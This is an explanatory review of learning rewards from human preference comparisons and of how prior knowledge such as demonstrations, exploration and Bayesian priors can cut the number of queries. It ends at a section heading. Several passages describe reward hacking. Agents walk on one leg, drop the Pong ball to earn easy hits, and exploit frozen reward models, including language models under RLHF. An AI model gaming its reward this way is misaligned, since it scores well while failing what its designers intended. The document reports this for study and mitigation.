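# Using prior knowledge to reduce human preference queries in reward learning

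## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and where prior knowledge enters

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training changes the policy to maximize the total reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses an Atari game as its running example, in which the state is the picture on the screen, the actions are the player's possible moves, and the reward is the score.

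Unlike Atari games, most tasks do not come with a score, so somebody has to write the reward by hand, which is harder than it looks. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) trained a simulated two-legged robot on a standard benchmark reward for walking, and the robot reached the maximum score while using only one leg. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly on the reward it has but fails at what the designer wanted.

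Preference-based reward learning fits a reward function to human comparisons instead of relying on a hand-written formula. In each comparison, a person watches two short pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. People can recognise a good backflip even if they can't perform one or write an equation for it. But the method needs many answers, from hundreds for simple simulated movements to tens of thousands for some robot-arm tasks. Engineers nearly always know something about the task before they collect any of these answers. They may have recordings of people doing it, data from a related task, a simulator, a rough reward function of their own, or a pretrained model that can judge the result. If the learner starts from this prior knowledge, people only need to provide the information it doesn't cover.

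### The preference loop

Most later work uses the loop from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The agent acts, at first more or less at random, and the program cuts short segments from its behaviour, one to two seconds long in the paper's experiments. In a preference query, the program shows a person two segments side by side. The person's answer, called a preference label, is left, right, equally good, or "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to assign rewards that agree with the labels collected so far. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy on the reward model's output, and the program cuts new segments from the improved policy's behaviour.

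Fitting a reward to comparisons requires an assumption about how rewards produce answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the odds of preferring a segment grow exponentially with its lead in total reward. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments and $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward that the model assigns to action $a$ in state $s$. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

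$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^2,a_t^2)}.$$

Training adjusts $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which adds up how badly the predictions missed:

$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{queries}} \big( \mu_1 \ln \hat p + \mu_2 \ln(1-\hat p) \big).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment, and $(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ is the label, which is (1, 0) if the person chose the first segment, (0, 1) if they chose the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

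Suppose the reward model gives one segment a total reward of 2 and another a total of 1. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73%. If the person does prefer it, the query adds $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. If the person prefers the second, the query adds 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the totals or reverses it. Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between them. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot determine the overall level of the reward, so Christiano and colleagues normalised it.

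They also changed the formula to assume that 10% of answers are random. People misclick and lose concentration even when one segment is far better, but under the plain model the chance of error approaches zero as the better segment's lead grows. With the change, the 73% in the example becomes 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%.

People also need to keep labeling comparisons throughout training. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a reward model trained only on labels collected at the start captured only part of the goal. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

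### The 2017 baseline

To measure how well this works, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward, but hid it from the learner and kept it for evaluation. Such a hidden score is called the ground-truth reward. Researchers can also use it to save human labor by replacing people with a scripted teacher, a program that answers each query by checking which segment earned more ground-truth reward.

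Experiments on eight simulated robotics tasks compared 700 queries to a human with 350, 700 and 1,400 queries to the scripted teacher, and with reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward on all eight tasks. With 1,400, it did slightly better than reinforcement learning on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward soon afterwards. Human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, except on the four-legged Ant, where they were clearly better. The instructions had told the contractors to prefer an upright robot, and this small piece of prior knowledge, passed on through the labels, turned out to help. Each human curve comes from a single run, while the others average five, so the comparison between human and scripted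 labels is only approximate.

On seven Atari games, the number of human queries was larger, at 5,500, and the results were more mixed. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, so the experiments with people took between half an hour and five hours of their time.

Christiano and colleagues thought that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring diminishing returns. They valued the work of giving 5,000 Atari labels at about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. This argument is reasonable for games that anyone can judge after five minutes of play, but it is weaker when the judge must be an expert or the robot is physical, and weaker still for harder tasks. Some of the robot-arm experiments in PEBBLE allowed up to 50,000 labels from a scripted teacher. At three to five seconds per label, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to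 give that many.

Many simulated environments end an episode when the robot falls over or the player dies, and an agent can learn from this alone that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their experiments so that only the comparisons would guide the agent. If an experimenter leaves them in, the environment supplies prior knowledge that goes uncounted.

### PEBBLE: better first questions, and no wasted experience

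In the robotics experiments of 2017 a quarter of all the comparisons came from the start of training, when the policy was still random. A person asked to choose between two clips of a robot twitching on the floor has little to go on, and the answer tells the reward model little about walking. PEBBLE, on which many later methods build, starts by dealing with this. Before the first query the agent explores without any task, and its only reward is for novelty:

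$$r^{\mathrm{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state among the states it has already visited. A state far from everything seen so far earns more, so the agent spreads out and finds varied, more coherent ways of moving. The first queries then show people something worth comparing.

The other change was to reuse stored experience. Christiano and colleagues used learning algorithms that train only on fresh behaviour, because old rewards go out of date as new labels change the reward model. This wastes a great deal of simulation. Lee and colleagues instead used soft actor-critic, which learns from a store of past experience, and they recomputed all the stored rewards each time the reward model changed.

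The PEBBLE paper compares its method with its own reimplementation of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues. On three locomotion tasks with a scripted teacher, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries matched its underlying algorithm trained on the true reward. The older method, with as many as 2,100 queries, performed worse than its own underlying algorithm trained on the true reward. When the components were tested separately on a four-legged walking task, relabelling improved performance greatly and exploration improved it further. The researchers also served as teachers themselves, and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 queries and a two-legged robot to walk on both legs with 200. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 queries for a backflip on the same kind of one-legged robot. The difference is large, but nobody ran the two methods side by side on the backflip, and success was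 judged only by whether the video looked right.

PEBBLE is now mainly a baseline that newer methods build on. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, ran it on six simulated robot-arm tasks with 250 to 1,000 labels per task, compared with the 2,500 to 50,000 that Lee and colleagues had allowed on similar tasks. It succeeded 53% of the time on average. Their additions to PEBBLE raised this to 86%, and the same additions to a different base method reached 97%.

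### Counting the queries that a prior can save

Prior knowledge should help because it leaves fewer reward functions to tell apart. An answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives this limit as the main weakness of comparisons relative to demonstrations. If there are 1,024 equally likely candidate reward functions and one is correct, the best possible query splits them in half, so finding the correct one takes at least $\log_2 1024 = 10$ queries, even if every answer is correct. If prior knowledge has already narrowed the candidates to 32, the minimum is 5.

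Real answers contain errors. If each is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, it carries only

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For answers that are right 90% of the time this comes to 0.53, and the 10 queries become about 19. The 5 become 9 or 10. The prior still halves the bill, but it now saves more than nine queries where it used to save five, so prior knowledge is worth more when the people answering are unreliable.

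These figures leave out the cost of being sure. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out the number of noisy comparisons needed to find an item's place in a sorted list of $n$ with error probability $\delta$. For long lists it approaches

$$(1-\delta)\frac{\log_2 n}{I(p)} + \frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

The second term does not depend on $n$. It covers the queries needed to check the answer once the search has found it, so a shorter list doesn't reduce it. With 10% errors and a required certainty of 99%, the formula gives about 24 queries for 1,024 candidates and about 15 for 32. The formula may be inaccurate for lists this short, so the numbers are only a guide, but they suggest that a prior which removes half the uncertainty removes somewhat less than half of the queries.

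Actual reward learning is much less efficient than this. A neural network can represent far more than 1,024 rewards, a query that splits the candidates evenly may not exist among the behaviour the agent has produced, and a query that is ideal in theory may be too hard for a person to answer usefully. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast its passenger wants it to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Halving the range means asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, and no passenger can tell the difference. So the count is only a lower limit, but it shows that a prior can in principle reduce the number of bits that must come from human answers.

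### Bayes' rule, and the price of a wrong prior

A prior need not strike candidates off a list. It can make some more probable than others, and Bayes' rule then combines it with the evidence. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule in the form

$$p(r \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid r)\,p(r)}{p(D)}.$$

Here $p(r)$ is the probability of reward $r$ before the data $D$, $p(D \mid r)$ is the probability of seeing such data if $r$ were the true reward, and $p(r \mid D)$ is the updated belief. In that work the data are demonstrations, recordings of someone performing the task. For preference labels, $p(D \mid r)$ is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities of all the answers. Taking logarithms ties the rule to the loss above. If every label is a clear choice, then

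$$-\log p(r \mid D) = \mathrm{loss}(r) - \log p(r) + \text{constant},$$

so minimising the cross-entropy loss alone amounts to treating all rewards as equally likely beforehand. The 2017 method added a penalty on large network weights, which is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. It had a prior, then, but one with nothing in it about backflips or Pong. The choice of $p(r)$ is where knowledge of the task can go in, as *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out before settling on a uniform prior itself.

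With a graded prior, the average number of queries depends on the prior's entropy rather than on the number of candidates. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański showed in *Noisy searching* (2021) that a learner who knows the prior distribution needs on average about $H/I(p)$ queries, up to smaller terms, where $H$ is the entropy of the prior, its average uncertainty in bits. If 90% of the probability is on a favoured group of 32 of the 1,024 rewards, and the other 10% is spread evenly over the rest, the entropy is 6.0 bits. Keeping the other 992 candidates adds about one query on average, compared with ruling them out.

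That small precaution is worthwhile because a prior can be wrong. *The entropy of lies* (2018) proves that a search guided by a prior needs roughly $\log_2(1/q)$ questions, plus terms for false answers, where $q$ is the prior probability of the truth. For the 1,024 rewards and error-free answers, the numbers of questions are as follows.

| Prior probability of the favoured 32 | Queries if the true reward is among them | Queries if it is not |
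|---|---|---|
| 3% (all 1,024 equally likely) | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 5.2 | 13.3 |
| 99.9% | 5.0 | 19.9 |
| 100% | 5 | no number is enough |

Raising the prior's confidence from 90% to 99.9% saves a fifth of a query when the prior is right and adds almost seven when it is wrong. The 90% prior saves queries on average if the favoured group contains the true reward more than 40% of the time. For the 99.9% prior, that threshold is about two-thirds. Averaged over many tasks, the number of extra queries from using the assumed distribution instead of the true one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

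The last row differs from the others because no number of labels can restore a reward that the prior excluded. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. The error can go unnoticed as long as the answers never rule out every remaining candidate. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a small example in which a signal occurs two thirds of the time, but the learner considers only the values four fifths and one half. As evidence accumulates, the learner grows more certain of four fifths, the closer of the two in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If answers are error-free, the learner will eventually receive one to which every remaining candidate gave probability zero. This makes the problem visible, because the update is then undefined, as *Leveraged Learning* (2026) notes.

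### Three places for prior knowledge to enter

Prior knowledge can shape the belief about the reward, the behaviour that people see, and the choice of query.

The prior belief about the reward is the term $p(r)$ in Bayes' rule. It can come from demonstrations, a hand-written reward, or a reward model trained on earlier tasks. Supplying this prior is the most direct way to reduce the number of bits the search has to find, but it is also the most subject to the drawbacks in the table.

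Prior knowledge can make each answer more informative by improving the behaviour that people compare, without changing the prior $p(r)$. PEBBLE's exploration phase does this using only experience of how the robot can move, with no knowledge of the task. Demonstrations have a stronger effect because they start the agent near competent behaviour, and a simulator can produce segments that the agent has not yet reached by itself. Mistakes in this kind of knowledge are usually less harmful than mistakes in $p(r)$, because poor segments waste queries but do not rule out the right reward.

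Many methods choose the pair with the highest expected information gain, which depends on what the learner does not yet know. If the current belief already predicts an error-free answer with 90% confidence, asking yields 0.47 bits on average, compared with one bit when both answers are equally likely. Knowledge about people can also guide the choice. Ni and colleagues select pairs in which the robot arm moves noticeably and in clearly different directions, because they expect people to label such pairs more reliably. When they made 10% of the labels wrong, success rates dropped sharply. In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) object to drawing queries from old behaviour that the current policy would hardly ever produce. They favour pairs that are likely under the current policy, and report better results than earlier methods on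 locomotion and robot-arm tasks.

### Labels, steps and hours

Claims about savings are hard to compare because "sample efficiency" can refer to the number of preference labels, the number of steps the agent takes in its environment, or the time people spend. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), training a simulated agent to do a backflip took about 900 labels, less than an hour of a person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. By comparison, the team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and found the resulting backflip less elegant. OpenAI called the sample efficiency of learning from preferences promising, referring to the number of labels. PEBBLE uses "sample efficiency" for environment steps and "feedback efficiency" for labels.

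The number of comparisons, the human time and the number of environment steps can vary independently. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as some earlier studies that asked people to judge whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time because their clips were so short. In their experiments, longer clips were more useful per query but less useful per frame watched. Relabelling stored experience mainly saves steps. Ni and colleagues report savings in labels and steps separately. On a door-locking task, their method came close to 100% success with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Across six tasks, it did better after 500,000 steps than the others did after a million.

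Most benchmark papers fix a budget of labels and measure what the agent achieves with it. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) standardized this by dividing the agent's return by the return of the same kind of agent trained on the true reward, and repeating the measurement for several budgets. When the teacher is scripted, such comparisons leave out human time and the effort that went into the prior. A method that starts from ten demonstrations and then asks 100 questions needs fewer labels than one that asks 200, but it may take more human time.

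## Demonstrations and comparisons in nine Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) was the first large test of demonstrations in deep preference learning. It came a year after the original method and shared three authors with it. The researchers wanted to address two weaknesses. Random early behaviour gives people little to compare, and they estimated that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour. They assumed 750 labels an hour, and their human labellers made mistakes 5 to 10% of the time. At those rates, the earlier formula for noisy answers gives at most 400 to 535 bits an hour.

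A recording of someone playing well helps with both problems. It shows the agent places it would not find alone, and it contains 15 actions for every second of the player's time.

### Pretraining the policy

The agent in these experiments is a deep Q-network. For each action $a$ available in state $s$, the network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking that action, and the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Ibarz and colleagues trained this network on the recordings before it played at all, with a method from Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. Its central part is the large-margin loss:

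$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E).$$

Here $a_E$ is the action the demonstrator took, and $\ell$ is zero for that action and a fixed margin for every other. The loss is zero only when the value of the demonstrator's action exceeds the value of every other action by at least the margin, which Ibarz and colleagues set to 1. If the network assigns 2.0 to the demonstrator's action and 1.7 to the best alternative, the loss is $1.7 + 1 - 2.0 = 0.7$, and training widens the gap between the two values.

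Pretraining does little without the margin loss, as Hester and colleagues explain. The demonstrator leaves most actions untried in any given state, so the recordings contain no evidence about their value. Ordinary Q-learning bases each value on the highest value in the next state, so it would pick up arbitrary guesses about untried actions and spread them through the network. The margin loss keeps those guesses below the value of the demonstrator's action.

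Ibarz and colleagues pretrained the policy twice. The first round taught the agent to imitate the recorded demonstrations, and the agent then played to produce segments for the first queries. Once the reward model had learned from the answers, the second round trained the agent on the model's rewards as well as on imitation. The usual preference loop followed. The demonstrations stayed in the agent's memory throughout, and the margin loss still applied to them, so the agent kept learning partly by imitation.

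A small visual difference between the demonstrations and live play could make the method fail. The experimenters blacked out the on-screen score so that the agent could not read it. When they accidentally did this slightly differently in the recordings than in live play, the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depended on demonstrations.

### Automatic labels

The second use of the recordings was to produce preference labels without asking anyone. Each query in the initial batch shows two segments from the pretrained agent. The program pairs each segment with a randomly chosen one from the demonstrations and records that the demonstration is better. An initial batch of $k$ queries therefore adds $2k$ automatic labels, and later batches add none. In the largest experiments, 500 initial queries produced 1,000 automatic labels, which added about 15% to the 6,800 labels of the whole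 run.

This small addition can still matter when points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, most pairs of segments are ties because neither segment contains any points, and the reward model learns little from them. An automatic label always favours the demonstration, so it can teach the reward model to value the places a good player visits, even before the agent has scored there. But these labels assume that any moment of the demonstration is better than any moment of the agent's play, which is false if the demonstrator is weak.

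Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) later extended the idea to language models in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. They ranked fewer than ten writing samples from one person above everything the model wrote, and drew new examples from the model as it improved. When they drew examples only at the start, as Ibarz and colleagues had, the average win rate against other versions fell from 70.1% to 57.3%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Fresh automatic labels might have helped in Atari too, but only while the agent was still worse than the demonstrator, whom it could overtake. Learning a person's writing style doesn't have this limit, because their own writing remains the best example of it however good the model becomes.

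### The design

Ibarz and colleagues used six games from earlier work and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are hard to explore. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each game. At 15 steps per second, the recordings last 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert.

Each agent trained for 50 million steps. The segments were 25 steps long, or about 1.7 seconds. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 collected before reinforcement learning began and the rest collected at a decreasing rate afterwards. Three shorter schedules had a half, a quarter and a sixth as many labels, with 1,133 in the smallest. The program chose segments at random because choosing the ones the reward model was uncertain about had not helped.

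In most experiments, a scripted teacher answered the queries using the game score, and each set-up was run three times. In a smaller set, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning answered the queries. These experiments used the full and half schedules, with demonstrations but without automatic labels, and were run once per game.

### Results by type of game

The table shows approximate scores with all 6,800 scripted labels, next to the demonstrator's average.

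| Game | Demonstrator | Labels alone | Labels, demonstrations and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from extra labels | 35,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
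| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

Demonstrations helped a great deal in the first four games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent trained on preferences alone made no progress on any schedule, because it never reached behaviour worth preferring. Using a fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, improved results significantly, and using half worked about as well as using the full set. Private Eye was the only game in which adding preference labels to a pretrained agent made it perform worse than pure imitation, unless the automatic labels were also used.

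In Q\*bert, training with 1,133 labels and demonstrations produced a higher score than training with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. This is the clearest reduction in labels in the paper, but it depends partly on a weak baseline. Christiano and colleagues had used a different algorithm to train agents without demonstrations, which scored 13,000 with 5,500 labels but only 5,000 with 3,300 labels.

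Demonstrations made no significant difference in most of the other games. Pong was easy to learn from a few scripted labels in any set-up. Seaquest scores were low in every set-up because the agent never learned to resurface. The experimenters had hidden the ends of episodes from the agent and substituted a small penalty, which was less than the reward the agent could get by staying underwater and shooting.

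The demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the demonstrator averaged 641 points and every trained agent scored higher. The margin loss kept pulling the agent back towards the demonstrator's weaker play. In Breakout, the automatic labels were harmful. Good players dig a tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind it, but the demonstrator never did this, so the labels ranked ordinary play above the agent's without ever showing the best strategy. Hester and colleagues had already noted that their human player was much worse than a standard deep Q-network at Breakout and Pong.

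Demonstrations saved labels, then, in games that were hard to explore and had a demonstrator who knew where to go. A later theoretical result depends on a similar condition. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an algorithm that imitates $n$ demonstrations and then uses $T$ rounds of comparisons to search only among policies close to the imitation. The size of this search region shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The algorithm's regret is the total amount by which the policies it tries fall short of the best one. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most

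$$\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{n}\Big)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}},$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability with which the expert visits any situation. Four times as many demonstrations halve the second term, and with $T$ fixed the whole bound tends to zero as $n$ grows. But the proof assumes that the demonstrator plays optimally. With a demonstrator like the one in Enduro, a smaller search region would shut out the better policies, just as an overconfident prior shuts out the true reward.

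### The cost of imitating for good

In the hard games, the agents still fell far short of their demonstrator, scoring 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge to the demonstrator's 33,220. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, blamed the margin loss, which trains the network to copy actions without accounting for the demonstrator's goal. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), discussed later, adds that information found only in the demonstrations may be forgotten or never used.

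Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the margin loss during training. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

Brown and colleagues dropped imitation. They took 12 weak recordings per game, ranked them from worst to best, and fitted a reward model to the ranking with the same Bradley–Terry loss. A new agent then trained on that reward with no further queries. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best recording had scored 32, but zero in Hero. With recordings by human novices, the method beat the best human episode in Q\*bert but not in Montezuma's Revenge. A ranking can therefore supply a reward with very little human effort where the agent can explore by itself, but in the hardest games a ranking of weak play does not replace imitation.

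### Whether human time is halved

Ibarz and colleagues write that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given performance. Their main evidence comes from pooling all nine games, with each game's scores rescaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the best result in any set-up. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 ordinary labels, the lowest score across the games was higher than the median score with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

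That comparison counts only labels. An appendix to the paper adds the time spent playing, and the claim still roughly holds because the recordings are short. At 750 labels an hour, the full schedule takes 9.1 hours. Half of it takes 4.5 hours, and the recordings add 12 to 84 minutes, for a total of 4.7 to 5.9 hours, or 52 to 65% of the original time. The saving is larger in Q\*bert, where 1,133 labels and 84 minutes of play take 2.9 hours.

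The appendix leaves out the time the tester took to get good at the games, and it counts an hour of expert play the same as an hour of a contractor's labeling. This may not matter much for Atari, but it would for surgery or flying, where experts are scarce and recording a demonstration may require real equipment. The hours are also mostly hypothetical, since a script gave the answers in all but a few of the experiments.

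The result said to hold "typically" also varied widely between games. In Montezuma's Revenge, none of the labelling schedules tested could replace the demonstrations, so a ratio cannot be calculated. In Enduro, the 47 minutes of recorded play made performance worse.

### Why people taught less well than the script

Human answers did better than scripted ones only in Beamrider, about as well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. With a single run per game, small differences mean little, but Ibarz and colleagues found specific causes for the large ones.

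The contractors made errors in 5 to 10% of their comparisons. When the scripted experiments were rerun with deliberate mistakes at that rate, performance changed little in most games. It fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because so few comparisons there carry any information that each wrong one counts for more.

The contractors also judged play by criteria that differed from the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down segments in which the character died, though the score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, and the agent sometimes found it worthwhile to drop the ball and collect an easy hit on the restart. In both cases the reward model learned the contractors' preferences, but the agent was evaluated on the score. Some of the gap between human and scripted teachers therefore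 reflects different goals, since the scripted teacher derives its preferences from the score.

Another cause was that the contractors, trying to help, tended to prefer segments in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the paper calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movement because it had earned approval. Such guidance does not always backfire, since a preference for an upright robot had helped the four-legged Ant in the 2017 experiments. In these games, though, demonstrations were the more reliable way to direct an agent.

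More recently, *OPRIDE* (2026) used human answers on Atari and did better than its competitors on all five games tested. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game. The method selects its queries from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so the people never had to wait for an agent to find something worth judging. The experiment did not include a scripted teacher for comparison.

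### Reusing a frozen reward model

A new agent should be able to learn from a reward model that has captured the goal, without further queries. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model from the best run of each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model rewarded too highly.

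In the normal loop, such behaviour soon appears in the segments that people see, and their answers correct the model. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only after labelling had stopped, and concluded that continuing feedback prevents it in Atari. The labels therefore produced one good agent but, in the three hardest games, no reward that a second agent could use.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for the cause in simpler settings. On a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original agent trained between queries while keeping the number of labels the same. Longer training improved the original agent, but agents retrained on its frozen reward did worse. They argue that a quickly improving agent produces mostly good segments, so the reward model is trained on few examples of bad behaviour or of the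 path from bad to good. A new agent starts out behaving badly, so it needs accurate rewards for those cases. Pretraining on demonstrations also makes the labelled segments show more competent play, so it may make a reward model harder to reuse, though neither paper tested this.

McKinney and colleagues removed the failures in a small two-room environment by averaging five reward models, because a single network sometimes gave very high rewards to places it had not been trained on. They warn that this fix may not work on larger problems. Christiano and colleagues had used such an ensemble, but Ibarz and colleagues had not. Retraining does not always fail. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new agents did well on most of the repaired rewards, though one got worse with longer training.

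Outside Atari, it is less clear whether fresh labels are enough to stop the exploitation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained a language model's reward model on new preferences over four rounds. Exploitation shrank with each round but remained after the fourth, and for most variants the gains flattened after the third. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator on a frozen reward model. Within 1,000 updates, the predicted reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28. Refitting the reward model on the generator's latest output still ended in collapse unless the training also tied the generator to real videos.

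In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to list the tricks a policy was using to raise its score, then retrained the reward model on them. The policy also exploited the retrained model. The policy did better when a second model checked for such tricks throughout training and subtracted a penalty for each one it found.

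## Demonstrations as a starting belief about the reward: DemPref

The Atari agents used demonstrations mainly to learn how to act, whereas DemPref, a method for robots, uses them to narrow down what the person wants before asking the first question. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. Bıyık and colleagues then added a better way of choosing questions and a theorem about the order in which to collect the data. Both papers start from the same trade-off. A demonstration contains a lot of information, but some of it is wrong because robot arms are hard to control. The answer to a comparison is more reliable but contains much less information.

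### From a demonstration to a belief

DemPref has no neural reward model. Instead, an engineer picks a few features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory, the full course of one attempt at the task. For a robot arm reaching for a goal, the researchers used its distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle. The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features:

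$$R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi).$$

Here $\Phi(\xi)$ is the vector of feature values and $\omega$ is the vector of weights, scaled to have length at most 1. Learning the reward then means finding three or four numbers. The program keeps a belief $b(\omega)$, a probability distribution over the possible weights that starts out uniform.

Updating the belief from a demonstration requires an assumption about how people demonstrate. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of a demonstration grows exponentially with its reward:

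$$P(\xi^D \mid \omega) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta^D\, \omega\cdot\Phi(\xi^D)\big)}{\sum_{\xi}\exp\big(\beta^D\, \omega\cdot\Phi(\xi)\big)}.$$

The number $\beta^D$ is the rationality coefficient. When it is zero, the modeled person demonstrates at random, so the program learns nothing from the demonstrations. As it grows, the modeled person comes closer to always demonstrating the best possible trajectory. The Bradley–Terry model is the same rule with only two options.

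The sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory the person could have demonstrated, which is hard to compute. Both papers leave it out and set the initial belief to

$$b^0(\omega) \propto \exp\Big(\beta^D\, \omega\cdot\sum_{\xi^D}\Phi(\xi^D)\Big)\,P(\omega).$$

After each query $Q$, Bayes' rule turns the current belief $b$ and the person's answer $q$ into a new belief:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\omega) = \frac{b(\omega)\,P(q \mid Q,\omega)}{\int b(\omega')\,P(q \mid Q,\omega')\,d\omega'}.$$

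Suppose an arm has to reach a cup without knocking over a vase. The features are progress towards the cup and clearance from the vase, and only three weight vectors are possible. A person demonstrates a trajectory with feature values (3, 2), and $\beta^D$ is 1. The program then shows trajectory 1, with values (4, 0), and trajectory 2, with values (2, 4). The person prefers trajectory 2.

| Weights (cup, vase) | Belief at the start | Reward of the demonstration | Belief after the demonstration | Chance of preferring trajectory 2 | Belief after the answer |
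|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 33% | 3.0 | 31% | 12% | 7% |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 33% | 3.6 | 57% | 69% | 72% |
| (0, 1) | 33% | 2.0 | 12% | 98% | 21% |

The demonstration multiplies the three starting beliefs by $e^{3.0}$, $e^{3.6}$ and $e^{2.0}$, or 20.1, 36.6 and 7.4. Rescaling the results to add up to one gives the fourth column. The answer then multiplies these by the probabilities in the fifth column. The demonstration mainly lowers the probability that the person cares only about the vase, while the answer lowers the probability that they care only about the cup. Without the demonstration, the same answer would have made "only the vase" the most probable, at 55% compared with 39% for the mixed weights.

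Leaving out the denominator can make the belief overconfident. If the three trajectories in the example were the only possible ones, the full formula would give 36%, 47% and 17% after the demonstration, which is less confident than the shortcut's result. The shortcut also makes the belief depend on where each feature has its zero. For example, adding 10 to the clearance of every trajectory changes the shortcut's result, even though it doesn't affect the person's choice.

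### Choosing the next question

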